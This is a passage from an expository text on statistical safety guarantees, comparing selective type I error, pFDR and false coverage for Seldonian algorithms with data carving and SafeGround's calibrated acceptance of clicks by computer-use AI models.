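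Splitting the data also solves this problem, so the held-out safety test in a Seldonian algorithm already limits the selective type I error to δ.

This guarantee extends to many sites without coordination between them. Fithian and colleagues prove that if independent research groups each control this error at 5%, in the long run they falsely reject at most 5% of the true null hypotheses they test. They add that the FDR has no equivalent result. For the 1,000 hospitals, the guarantee means that at most 5% of the 900 unsafe candidates pass, but it doesn't limit the unsafe share of the 71 returned policies.

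A stricter test can take into account that a policy has already passed the algorithm's test. An unsafe borderline candidate has a 5% chance of reaching z = 1.645 and a 0.25% chance of reaching z = 2.81, so 5% of the unsafe policies that the algorithm returns have a z of at least 2.81. A regulator who reviews only returned policies could use 2.81 as the cutoff, and the test would be valid given that selection. About 2 of the 45 unsafe policies and 3 or 4 of the 26 safe ones would pass. About 39% of the policies that pass are still unsafe, even though the test works as intended, because it limits only the probability that an unsafe policy passes. The probability that a passing policy is unsafe also depends on b and on the power.

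A simulation by Fithian and colleagues shows that a test with more power can have a smaller share of errors among its findings, even if its error rate is slightly higher. They used 75 of 100 observations to pick variables for a regression from 200 candidates, seven of which had a real effect. The search picked about nine irrelevant variables on average. When it also found all seven real ones, a test on the other 25 observations detected each real variable 47% of the time and wrongly accepted each irrelevant one 5% of the time. Their method, data carving, also uses the information left in the first 75 observations after the selection. It detected real variables 97% of the time, with an error rate of 6%. If there were also about nine irrelevant variables in those cases, roughly 12% of the variables accepted by the split test were irrelevant, compared with 8% for data carving. Data carving could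 in principle make better use of a hospital's training records too, but Fithian and colleagues warn that its cutoffs can be hard to compute.

The main difference between these rates is what they divide by. The table applies each of them to the group with 90% unsafe candidates.

| Rate | What it counts | Out of | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per run | unsafe policies returned | 1,000 runs | 4.5% |
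| Selective type I error | unsafe policies returned | 900 unsafe candidates | 5% |
| Failure rate among returned policies (pFDR) | unsafe policies returned | 71 returned policies | 63% |
| False coverage rate of the ordinary bounds | bounds above the true performance | 71 returned policies | 70% |

### When the rate among acceptances can be measured

Some systems limit the error rate among the outputs they accept. *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) does this for AI models that operate a computer by predicting where to click, given a screenshot and an instruction. A wrong click could, for example, approve a payment. SafeGround accepts a click only if the model's estimated uncertainty is low enough, and otherwise withholds it or passes the task to a stronger model.

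SafeGround measures uncertainty by sampling ten predictions from the model and checking how widely they are spread over the screen. It then uses calibration tasks, for which the correct screen area is known, to set a cutoff, which is the highest uncertainty at which it accepts a click. For each possible cutoff, it counts the accepted clicks and how many of them are wrong, then computes a 95% upper limit on the error rate among accepted clicks. It chooses the highest cutoff whose upper limit is within the user's risk limit. For example, if a cutoff accepts 200 calibration clicks and 56 of them are wrong, the observed error rate is 28% and the upper limit is 33.7%, so the cutoff would meet a risk limit of 34%.

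The method guarantees, with probability at least 95%, that the chance of an accepted click being wrong is within the risk limit. Strictly, each upper limit on that chance is valid only for a cutoff fixed in advance, so choosing among many cutoffs on the same calibration tasks brings back the multiple-comparisons problem. But when Wang and colleagues tested six models, the average error rate among accepted clicks stayed within every risk limit they tried.

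This is possible because one calibration set contains many accepted clicks, and each is easy to check for correctness. For a Seldonian algorithm, each acceptance is a returned policy, which takes a whole data set to produce and a simulator or a lot of extra data to check.

The impossibility result also applies to SafeGround, because SafeGround can fail to find a solution. For one of the six models, no cutoff met a risk limit of 42% or less. The 95% is therefore a share of all calibrations, including those that find no cutoff. If a model's accepted clicks are wrong too often at every cutoff, any cutoff that passes exceeds the risk limit, just as every returned policy is unsafe when no safe policy exists.

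A regulator could use the same approach by following up returned policies and requiring a larger test margin in future. A 5% limit again requires at least 59 policies above the margin, all of them safe. Suppose the regulator chooses a margin of three standard errors in advance. In the group where half of the candidates are safe by two standard errors, about 80 policies meet that margin, and there is a roughly even chance that all of them are safe. In the group with 90% unsafe candidates, only three or four policies meet it, which is too few for the 5% limit.
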